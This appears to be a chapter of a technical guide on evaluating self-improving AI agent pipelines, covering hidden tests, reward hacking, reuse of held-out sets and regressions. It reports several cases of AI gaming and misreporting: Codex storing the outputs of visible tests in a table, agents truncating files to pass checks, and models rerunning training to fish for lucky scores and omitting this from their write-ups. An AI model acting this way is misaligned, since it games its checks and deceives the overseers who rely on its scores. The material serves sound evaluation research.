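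Wang and colleagues suggest that their result was flat because their agents already solved most Terminal-Bench tasks that a better harness could help with, and the rest were too hard for the models. The other studies make this explanation doubtful. Xu found that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 66.7% to 84.7% on 29 unseen tasks from the same version of Terminal-Bench, although it had started about as high as Wang and colleagues' agents. HarnessBank also gained on a version of this benchmark. The weak search method and the 10-task validation set are at least as likely to explain the flat result.

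A weaker model makes more mistakes that a harness can prevent, but it is also worse at writing the harness. HarnessBank avoids this problem by having a strong model write the harness for a weaker one. In Xu's study, each model wrote its own harness, and the stronger model in each family gained more. In Self-Harness, the fairly small Qwen3.5 model also wrote its own changes, yet it had some of the largest gains. Self-Harness used a gate that rejected changes that lowered either score, so a good gate may make up for a weaker author.

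The variety of the development tasks seems to matter too. When Chen and colleagues let the automated researchers optimize only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalize. With several benchmarks, a trick that suits only one is less likely to raise the overall score. Chen and colleagues also combined the benchmarks into one score using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. For the refund shop, 600 requests about many products and problems would be a better development set than 600 requests about kettles.

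A harness that works on new tasks may still not suit a new model. HarnessCompass's changes, developed with GPT-5.4, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the 450 unseen tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, so some of them helped both models. But when Luo and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the harness that had helped Qwen with mathematics, Gemini's score fell by 1.5 points. Gemini's problem was too little reasoning, and a harness developed for it raised its score by 15.3 points. If the refund shop switches language models, it should retest its harness with the new one.

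## Hidden tests and the gap between visible and real success

A pipeline can show the author a task but hide some of the checks on the result, instead of hiding whole tasks. This matters most when the author must build something from a specification and might otherwise write code to fit the checks.

Suppose the refund shop asks its author to build the gift-card tool from three written rules. Refunds may go only to payment methods the customer used, no method may get back more than it paid, and the tool must replace an expired gift card with a new one. The author receives 20 *visible tests*, each covering one rule or one simple situation. The shop withholds 20 *hidden tests* that combine these rules and situations. In one hidden test, a customer pays for a $60 order with $20 from a gift card and $40 from a bank card, then returns two $30 items a week apart. A tool that keeps no record of the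 first refund may send both refunds to the bank card, returning $60 to a card that paid only $40. The author never saw this test but did receive the rule that forbids this result.

The *visible-hidden gap* is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

If a program passes all 20 visible tests and 14 of the 20 hidden ones, the gap between its pass rates is 30 percentage points. A small gap alone doesn't show that a program is good, since one that does nothing scores zero on both sets and therefore has no gap.

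### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, of about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The paper calls the visible tests "validation tests", but the code's author can see them, unlike the tasks in the refund shop's validation set. A typical task has about 60 visible tests and 90 hidden ones. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows or filter the groups, and the hidden tests combine all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

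The experiments covered about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, which can use models from several companies. Strong and weak models both scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. A team choosing a model by its visible score would have missed most of the difference between them.

The gap was also larger on bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that nine in ten runs stay below, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). The group with the longest programs has fewer than ten tasks, including compilers and an operating system, whose parts depend heavily on one another, and this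 dependence may matter more than length.

The most extreme case came from a task to write a C compiler. During one run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program recognized each visible test program and reproduced its stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search procedure ranked candidates by visible score, it selected the table over the real compiler.

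Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that a join had added. The refund tool that fails to account for the first refund has the same kind of fault.

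More search did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried three procedures for choosing which version the agent should work on next, and with all three, the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search. The largest gaps often grew as the search went on.

Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, perhaps because the agent struggled to pass many more tests of closely connected code. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth 9 points.

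### Gains that disappear in use

An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), studied agents that optimize code over 100 steps. In 43 tasks, the agent tried to speed up a *GPU kernel*, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. The agent could see how fast the kernel ran by itself, while the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained with that kernel. In ten other tasks, the agent improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. It could see an algorithm's score on a few test cases, while the hidden measure was the score on the full set.

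In the study, an optimization counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible measure without improving the hidden one. This was true of 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimizations. The gap between the share of kernel tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

However, the definition can count a real kernel improvement as hacking. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, and a small fluctuation in timing could hide that gain. The results are better evidence that visible gains often have little practical value than that the agents were exploiting the test.

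The study also had the model review its own work for signs of hacking, either at random or whenever it reached a new best visible score. The table gives the share of optimizations that counted as hacking, averaged over three models:

| When the model reviewed its work | GPU kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
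| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on algorithms. Random reviews helped at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, which is also hard to explain, so some of these differences may be chance. The reviews did not change the visible score that decided which versions survived, which may be why they didn't help more consistently.

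### Gaming or honest failure

Both studies use the gap as a measure of reward hacking. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects that this measure counts ordinary mistakes as well as exploits. SpecBench's case studies support the objection, since Zhao and colleagues say that the database with disconnected features was not a deliberate hack.

SpecBench's test of a compiler developed elsewhere also supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line C compiler using GCC's "torture" tests, a large collection of difficult C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Claude couldn't have gamed SpecBench's visible tests, because they weren't used in the compiler's development. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, but it also accepted many invalid programs, such as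 one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture tests contain only valid programs, so they would not have exposed this fault.

EvilGenie, the contest-programming benchmark on which model judges did well, gives more direct evidence. Gabor and colleagues hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the clearly specified problems, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Manual review found that four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, two contained hardcoded answers, and three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. Three other shortcuts passed all the hidden tests. These false alarms and misses help explain why the hidden tests added little to the judges' findings.

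That result may not apply to SpecBench. Gabor and colleagues drew their visible and hidden tests from the same list, so a shortcut that passed one group had a good chance of passing the other. SpecBench's hidden tests are harder because they combine features. Judges are also likely to do worse on a 50,000-line compiler than on a short contest program. A pipeline could reasonably use hidden tests to check whether a program works and a judge to help explain why a program failed.

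The best evidence of gaming is often in the code itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs such as code that behaves differently for a sample input, an expected string or the name of a test file. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues did not count a program as hacking just because it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Their model judge also had to find values copied from the visible tests, or fixed answers that could not work in general.

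New tests of single features can help separate the causes. If the shop changes the amounts and dates in its 20 visible tests, a tool that memorized the answers will fail, but one that handles each rule separately will pass. If a tool passes these changed tests and fails only the tests that combine rules, its features probably don't work together. These results narrow down what needs fixing, but they can't show whether the author meant to cheat.

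Kezendirane used a more formal method, which undoes the suspected trick and recalculates the score. In this experiment, an agent had to check a set of orders against delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, but it could remove orders from the list or mark them complete without checking them. Three scripted runs with six orders had identical scores:

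| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders correct | Visible score after undoing the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked all six but made mistakes on three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Checked three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Checked three and removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The gap is 50 points in every run. The first run used no trick, so there was nothing to undo and its score stayed the same.

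Kezendirane then labelled 60 unscripted runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model tried one of two known tricks in 14 runs. It failed without cheating in another 35, and in 29 of these the visible score was higher than the true one. A reviewer who treated every such gap as cheating would have wrongly accused the model in those 29 runs. A simple program that looked for the two tricks caught all 14 attempts, while a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9, each with one false alarm.

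The program could recognize only tricks that somebody had already described, and the stronger model had trouble with new ones too. In 25 scripted runs, the agent raised its score by completing orders that weren't part of the task. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it as manipulation, even when its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. These results come from one artificial task. A more capable agent would probably make fewer honest mistakes, so a gap in its scores might be a stronger sign of gaming.

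The cause of the gap makes little difference to the decision to promote. The shop shouldn't release a tool that sends $60 to a bank card that was charged $40, whether the author cheated or forgot to record the first refund. But the cause does affect what the shop should do next. An author that made an honest mistake may need a clearer specification or a visible test that combines two rules. If the author hardcoded the answers, the shop should also check its other candidates for hardcoding.

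### Hidden tests that add no new requirement

A gap can also come from an unfair hidden test. *Relic* (2026) allows hidden test cases but not hidden requirements. If a specification asks a program to read JSON and CSV files, a hidden test may use a JSON file that the program's author has never seen, but not a YAML file, because the specification doesn't mention that format.

Real benchmarks often break this rule. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the task hadn't requested. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The harder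 SWE-bench Pro has similar problems, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, propose a question for finding overly strict tests: if several competent developers each wrote a correct solution after reading the specification, but not the tests or the original fix, would every solution pass? Two model judges applied this question to whole benchmarks and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On tasks with known answers, the judges flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

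Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since 29% of failing patches also passed when the model had to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. The gap between the two rates still suggests that the tests caused many of the original failures.

Hidden tests written by a model are likely to be too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checking programs for 222 tasks. Every model's programs were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that rejected 95% of wrong solutions but accepted only 67% of right ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, at least 88% of the wrongful rejections came from programs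 that rejected every solution they received. Running such a program on one solution known to be correct would have exposed the problem.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to look for requirements that the existing tests don't cover and write new tests for them. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. Another model then compares the test with the specification and rejects it if it requires something the specification doesn't. This second check is needed because a reference solution also contains arbitrary choices, and a test based on one of those would fail other correct programs.

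Yao and colleagues applied this method to 4,487 runs that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks, and found that 34.4% violated a task requirement. Some agents had overlooked a case, and others had gamed a test. One agent, for example, cut off the end of a compressed file to pass a size check, which left the file unreadable.

The refund shop can check its hidden tests in the same way. Suppose the customer in one test returns one of the two $30 items, and the test requires $10 to go to the gift card and $20 to the bank card. The three rules also allow the whole $30 to go to the bank card, so the test would fail a correct tool that refunds it that way. The shop should either add a rule for dividing partial refunds and tell the author about it, or accept any split that adds up to $30 and returns no more to either card than it paid. Before using the hidden tests, the shop should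 run them on two correct tools that divide refunds differently, which should pass every test, and on one that ignores earlier refunds, which should fail the test with two returns.

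## How repeated use wears out a held-out set

A fair hidden test still becomes less reliable as a pipeline makes more decisions with it. Suppose the refund shop's author proposes 40 candidates, and the evaluator scores each one on the same 200 validation tasks. Even if the author never sees a task, nobody tampers with the scores, and the checking program makes no mistakes, the winner's score will probably be too high, because the shop chose that candidate for its score.

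### The luck of the winner

An agent with a true pass rate of 80% won't pass exactly 160 of every 200 tasks, since some samples happen to suit it and others don't. The typical size of this error is the *standard error*. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}\approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 points. The score of one candidate is about as likely to be too low as too high. But suppose that none of the 40 candidates is any better than the current version, and that their scores are independent. The highest of 40 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.16 standard errors above the middle, so the winner will score about 86%, 6 points more than it deserves. This error is called *selection bias*. On the sealed test set, the same candidate would on average fall back to 80%.

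Selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. It would be 4.4 points for the best of 10, 7.1 for the best of 100 and 9.2 for the best of 1,000. A larger validation set reduces the bias. With 5,000 tasks, the best of 40 candidates would score only 1.2 points too high.

The 6-point figure is somewhat too high because candidates tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If all 40 behaved exactly like the current version, their scores would differ only because of tasks with inconsistent results. At the rate in the earlier example, about 27 of the 200 validation tasks would be inconsistent, and the best of the 40 scores would be about 3 points too high. If the candidates changed a lot of behaviour without improving it, the overestimate would be closer to 6 points.

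Choosing the top scorer is still reasonable because it is the best guess at the best candidate, but its score tends to overstate how good it is. This also applies to scores on the hidden tasks that Self-Harness used to accept changes. The problem is worse late in development. Early on, one candidate may be 15 points better than the rest and win on merit. Once the easy improvements are gone, the candidates are nearly equal, and luck has more influence on which one scores highest.

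### A worst-case bound

An average doesn't cover unusually bad luck, and the calculation above assumed that the results of one test had no influence on the next candidate. A bound that covers both starts with a single candidate, written before anyone has used the validation tasks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that its score on $n$ independent tasks is wrong by more than $t$:

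$$P\big(|\text{score}-\text{true pass rate}|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For $N$ candidates, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than $t$ can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is $2Ne^{-2nt^2}$. If the shop will tolerate a failure probability of $d$, it can set this sum equal to $d$ and solve for the error:

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/d)}{2n}}.$$

With $n=200$ and $d=0.05$, the error is at most 9.6 points for one candidate and 13.6 points for 40 candidates written in advance. Going from one candidate to 40 raises this limit by only 4 points because the number of candidates, $N$, is inside a logarithm.

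In a real pipeline, however, the author writes each candidate after learning what happened to the last one. The first candidate doesn't depend on the validation tasks. If the author learns only whether the gate accepted or rejected each candidate, the second could be either of two, the third any of four, and the fortieth any of $2^{39}$. That makes about $2^{40}$, or 1.1 trillion, possible candidates. The author will write only 40, but the bound has to cover all the possible candidates because the validation tasks help determine which 40 it writes. With $N=2^{40}$, the error rises to 28 points.

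*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used this kind of counting argument for any analyst who reuses data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applied it to AI agents that do machine-learning research. The argument works because the author's possible responses form a tree that is fixed before the first test, so the answers determine only which path the author takes through it.

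The bound also depends on what the author is told. If the author learns each exact total, such as 163 out of 200, there are 201 possible answers each time instead of two, and the bound rises to 73 points, which makes it useless. Withholding individual results is therefore not enough for a set that the shop plans to use many times. The evaluator should also withhold the total and report only whether the candidate passed the gate.

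These figures are upper bounds, and the usual error will be much smaller. They assume that the validation tasks are independent samples of the requests the agent will face. A set full of near-identical complaints about kettles would violate that assumption even if the shop rarely used the set.

### How yes-or-no answers add up

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal enough to matter when an author accumulates them. Suppose each of the 40 candidates adds one arbitrary rule to the agent's prompt, such as favouring the customer in doubtful cases when the order number ends in 37. Each rule happens to change the result of one validation task and is equally likely to fix or break it. On new requests, the rules do as much harm as good.

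The gate accepts a candidate whenever the validation score rises, and each new candidate builds on the last accepted one. The pipeline therefore keeps about 20 rules that happened to fix a task and discards about 20 that broke one. The final agent passes 180 of the 200 validation tasks, up from 160, but it still passes only 80% of new requests. If the author had tested all 40 rules separately on the original agent and promoted the best one, luck would have added only one task to the score.

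An author can do this without intending to. If the gate happens to accept two changes that shortened the agent's replies, the author may conclude that brevity helps and write more changes like them. Dwork and colleagues give an older example from statistics, known as Freedman's paradox. An analyst tests many variables unrelated to an outcome, keeps those that by chance seem related, and fits a model to the same data. The model then appears to show significant relationships that don't exist.

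### Answering with less information

The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for every test. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that this divides the available data by the number of tests. Testing 40 candidates on 200 fresh tasks each would require 8,000 requests with known outcomes, and the refund shop has 1,000. Most other remedies reuse the tasks but reveal less about them.

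*Thresholdout*, the method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, uses the development score to avoid revealing the held-out one. For each candidate, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. It scores the candidate on both the development set and the validation set.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a preset threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
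3. If the gap is smaller than the threshold, it reports the development score. The author could have calculated this score alone, so it learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the validation score with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the shop sets a threshold of 4 points. If a gift-card tool passes 85% of development tasks and 84% of validation tasks, the evaluator would probably report 85%. A candidate that memorized refund amounts might pass 90% of development tasks and 80% of validation tasks. The evaluator would then report about 81% and reduce the budget. The noise hides any single task's effect on the reported score, and an arbitrary rule that changed the validation score by half a point would usually be undetectable.

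But the guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose the noise in the answers is about 1 point and the budget allows five overfitted candidates. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, the shop would need 10,000 validation tasks to be 95% confident that a given candidate's validation score was within 10 points of its true pass rate. The counting argument gives a 10-point bound for 40 yes-or-no answers with about 1,600 tasks. Thresholdout makes more sense for a pipeline that makes thousands of queries, because its data requirement depends mainly on the budget for overfitted candidates.

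That budget may not last long in an agent pipeline. The author has studied the development traces, so most candidates will do better on those tasks than on the validation tasks. If the gap were as wide as the one between AgentDevel's development and test scores, almost every candidate would use up one unit of the budget. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, make the same objection in the case of scientists who explore data freely and produce many bad hypotheses.

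Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* (2015) was designed for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It publishes a new best score, rounded, only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. If the shop used a margin of 2 points and its best score was 80%, a candidate with 163 passes (81.5%) would get "80%", and one with 169 passes (84.5%) would get "84%". None of the 40 arbitrary rules could clear this margin alone, so the author would have no way to identify the lucky ones. But the Ladder also hides small real improvements. A change that truly helps by 1 point will usually leave the published score unchanged.

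### Budgets and fresh tasks

Bertran and colleagues use a simpler version of the Ladder that returns only "improved" or "not improved" and limits both the number of tests and the number of improvements. Limiting improvements matters because it greatly reduces the number of possible records of results. If the shop allows 40 tests but stops after the fourth promotion, the author could write any of 102,090 possible candidates instead of 1.1 trillion, and the bound for 200 tasks falls from 28 points to 19.5.

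Stopping at the first promotion reduces it to 13.6 points, the same as for 40 candidates written in advance. Until the first promotion, every answer is a rejection, so the answers can't change which candidate the author writes next. Nakkiran and Błasiok base their *Generic Holdout* on this observation. It lets a scientist test a very large number of false hypotheses on the same held-out data, provided each answer is only yes or no and the search ends after a few successes.

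This is a good reason to replace an agent pipeline's validation set after each promotion. The table shows how many tasks are needed to keep the worst-case error at 10 points with 95% confidence.

| How the shop uses the set | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Scores one candidate, once | 185 |
| Tests up to 40 candidates and replaces the set after the first promotion | 369 |
| Tests up to 40 candidates and stops after the fourth promotion | 761 |
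| Tests 40 candidates, with a yes or no for each | 1,571 |
| Tests 40 candidates, with the exact score for each | about 19,400 |

Four promotions with a new set each time would take 1,476 tasks, almost twice as many as four promotions on a single set. But each promotion would have its own allowance of 40 tests, and the tasks would be more recent. The shop receives new requests every day, so most of the work in building a new set is determining the right outcome for each one. The shop can also move the retired tasks to the development set.

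Unlike replacement, a budget needs no new tasks, but the search has to stop when the budget runs out. The shop should fix the limits before the search begins. Bertran and colleagues note that the guarantee is invalid if somebody sees the results and then picks limits to make the bound look good. The evaluator also has to count the tests of every author that shares results. Ten agents that test four candidates each and read one another's results use the set as much as one agent that tests 40. An author with limited tests will have more reason to try its ideas on the development set first and submit only the promising ones.

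*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) uses both a fixed budget of trials and new test data. A coding agent looks for better ways to combine economic forecasts until it has used up its trials. The researchers built the final test set, covering 2017 to 2025, after the search had ended, so no test file existed while the agent was searching. This safeguard takes little effort, but those years were already in the past. An agent with internet access could have downloaded the figures, as the paper acknowledges, and the underlying model might have learned some of them in training.

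Scoring agents repeatedly on a held-out set does no damage if nothing depends on the results. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) measures an agent on the same held-out tasks at several points in its development, but the results never influence an update. Methods that need to accept or reject changes use a separate validation set. Similarly, Bespoke Labs runs 24-hour tests in which AI agents can submit as often as they like and see a validation score each time, but never see their test score. The refund shop could track its sealed test score over time only if nobody acted on it. If an engineer saw the score fall and sent the author back to try again, the sealed set would become a second validation set.

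### Kaggle and ImageNet

In 2015, there seemed to be good evidence that people overfit reused test sets. Kaggle runs competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. When a competition ends, Kaggle scores the best entries on a second, unused test set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, by Dwork and colleagues, reported that these final scores often revealed significant overfitting to the leaderboard's test set, citing individual competitions and discussions on Kaggle's forums.

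Two larger studies from 2019, both summarized by Bertran and colleagues, were more reassuring. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final results of more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new test sets, but those that had done better on the old sets also tended to do better on the new ones. If reuse had caused most of the drop, many of the improvements on the old sets should have disappeared on the new ones.

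Large test sets only partly explain why the results held up so well. ImageNet's standard evaluation set has 50,000 images, so the worst-case error after 40 yes-or-no answers is only 1.8 points. But researchers have tested far more than 40 models on ImageNet, and after 10,000 yes-or-no answers the worst-case error would rise to 26 points.

Researchers have proposed several other reasons, and some apply to agent pipelines better than others. Mania and colleagues (2019) argued that submitted models tend to make similar predictions. A thousand similar models have fewer chances to score well by luck than a thousand unrelated ones. Candidate agents should often behave similarly too, because many pipelines produce them by making small edits to one official version. This similarity will protect a pipeline less if the pipeline explores many different designs or lets small edits accumulate over hundreds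 of rounds.

Feldman and colleagues (2019) showed that a test set is harder to exploit when each question has many possible answers. That should help with a benchmark like SWE-bench, where an arbitrary change to a program almost never fixes the bug. It helps the refund shop less, because many of its tasks are a choice between paying, refusing and passing the case to a person, so an arbitrary rule has a reasonable chance of turning a wrong decision into a right one.

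Zrnic and Hardt (2019) studied analysts who give more weight to recent results or stay close to their first ideas. These habits limit how well a person can exploit a long series of scores. An AI author may have similar habits, but a pipeline can give it a complete log of earlier tests to read before every new attempt. This explanation therefore seems the least likely to hold for a program that runs hundreds of trials.

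### Experiments with AI agents

The fourth explanation is that successful strategies are simple. A good image classifier may have taken hundreds of experiments to find, but an expert can describe it in a few words, and a description that short can contain little information about the quirks of a test set. Bertran and colleagues tested this directly with agents based on Claude Opus. The agents developed machine-learning models for eight datasets, covering tasks such as image recognition and language modelling, and some runs lasted several hundred rounds. The agents saw a validation score after each attempt, while the researchers measured real progress on a separate held-out set.

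Validation scores stayed close to the held-out scores on all eight datasets. The agents did at least as well on the held-out data when they were told only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. This suggests that the refund shop could hide exact scores from the author without slowing the author's progress.

Bertran and colleagues also had a model compress each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A fresh agent received this description and the training data, but no validation scores. It came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A fresh agent without a description did about as well as the original agent's first attempt.

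The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. They trained on those examples, and in 38 of 102 cases the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents given short descriptions reproduced none of these 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so the method raised a few false alarms.

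The refund shop could try the same check before a promotion. If the winning change is "look up how the customer paid and split the refund to match", a fresh author should be able to rebuild it from that sentence. The same author could not rebuild 20 arbitrary rules about order numbers from a description of that length. However, Bertran and colleagues tested training strategies rather than harnesses, and a long prompt full of special cases may be harder to summarize even when every line is useful.

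The main reason not to rely on these results is that the validation sets were large. Seven of the eight had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the other had 5 million tokens of text. With 5,000 examples, at most 50 tests and at most seven improvements, the worst-case error for the last improvement was 4.7 points. With the refund shop's 200 tasks, the same formula gives 23.5 points. Agents might behave just as well on a small set, but luck would have much more influence on which attempts they kept.

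Other evidence is less favourable. A 2025 reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer found that automated tuning of model settings often overfits the validation data. The effect was usually mild, but sometimes the chosen settings were worse than the defaults. *Compiled Agency* (2026), in which coding agents developed programs to play games such as StarCraft II, reports validation results of the kind the theory of reused held-out sets predicts.

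*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) comes closest to the refund shop's situation. It examined 16 runs of a method that searches for better harnesses. Choosing the final harness by its validation score, instead of its score on the search tasks, improved results on new tasks in some runs but didn't reliably prevent overfitting. In ALFWorld, a simulated household benchmark, the strong model that wrote the harness had filled it with knowledge specific to that benchmark. This shortcut worked on the search, validation and test tasks, so the gains looked genuine on all three, and no amount of fresh data from the same benchmark would reveal the problem.

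### Fishing for a lucky run

An agent can also create selection bias deliberately. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training language models that would match the gains from a recent human invention neither model had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that when both models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. The models' transcripts show that both knew this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own.

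Epoch AI excluded the gains from these reruns, which left Fable 5 with no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains, but its method also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding the reruns, Owen and Bye credited Sol with 15%. They say it is unclear how much of the behaviour was cheating and how much was confusion.

The models didn't need to see a held-out example or alter a scoring program to get an inflated score, because the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the runs measure. Bertran and colleagues' agents didn't overfit in the ordinary experiments, but those agents had neutral instructions and many real improvements to find. Epoch AI's models had a much harder problem, and a pipeline with no good ideas left to try is probably in a similar position.

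The refund shop should therefore let the evaluator, rather than the author, decide how many times to run each candidate. The evaluator should count every rerun against the budget, even if the code hasn't changed. Once it has chosen a winner, it should discard the winning score and run that candidate again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

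## Historical test sets and the control of regressions

Fresh tasks show how a candidate handles the requests customers send now, but not whether it still handles kinds of request that have become rare. The refund shop therefore also needs a *historical test set* of tasks from earlier versions and incidents, which the evaluator reruns to check that old behaviour still works.

### Why recent failures mislead

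Suppose the shop gives its author the previous week's complaints every Monday. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer will write again, but a customer who receives money by mistake usually won't. The author therefore sees many wrongful refusals and few wrongful payments, and each repair makes the agent a little more generous. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems.

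Tasks that still work generate no complaints, which makes old repairs easy to undo. If a line in the prompt has for the past year prevented refunds for parcels still in transit, no recent trace contains that failure, and the author may delete the line to shorten the prompt. Anthropic's course page *Continuous evals in CI* gives a similar invented example, set at an insurer. Someone trimming a coding agent's instructions removes a line that forbids logging the content of responses. The line looks redundant because another check already blocks fields marked as personal data. But one unmarked field contains free text, and the agent writes code that logs a customer's name and phone number. A test kept from earlier work fails, and the line is restored.

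The drift can be severe when the type of task changes. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, evolved harnesses on one kind of programming task and then on another. A harness evolved with the Meta-Harness method solved 94% of 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but only 32% of them after five more rounds on tasks that required new features. When the later tasks involved writing tests instead, the bug-fixing score fell by 98% with Meta-Harness and to zero with AHE.

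Zhao and colleagues linked 87% of the regressions to checks written for the newer tasks. For example, an agent that only writes tests has no reason to change the program, so the harness began to reject any submission that changed it. Fixing a bug requires changing the program, so adding this check to the best bug-fixing harness lowered the score from 96% to zero.

The shop's requests will change more gradually, so its losses should be smaller, but they would have the same cause. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes that cause formally: each update reduces errors only on the current tasks, so it isn't penalized for damaging older abilities.

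### Weighing fixes against regressions

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, divide the effect of a change into two parts. Let $Z$ be the current version's failure rate, $g$ the average change in the pass rate on tasks it failed, and $r$ the average change on tasks it passed. Then

$$\text{total change}=Zg+(1-Z)r.$$

On the shop's 200 validation tasks, the current version fails 40 and passes 160, so $Z=0.2$. A candidate that fixes 12 of the 40 failures has $g=0.3$, which adds 6 points to the overall pass rate. If it also breaks 13 of the 160 successes, $r$ is about $-0.081$, which subtracts 6.5 points. The total falls from 160 passes to 159, even though the candidate fixes 30% of the known failures.

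This gives a sufficient condition for improvement. Let $\lambda$ be the gain from failed tasks, already weighted by their share ($\lambda=Zg$), and let $\delta$ be the largest average change allowed on previously successful tasks. The candidate is better overall if

$$\lambda>(1-Z)\,\delta.$$

With $\lambda=0.06$ and $Z=0.2$, breakage must stay below 7.5%. Twelve regressions among the 160 successes would exactly cancel the 12 fixes.

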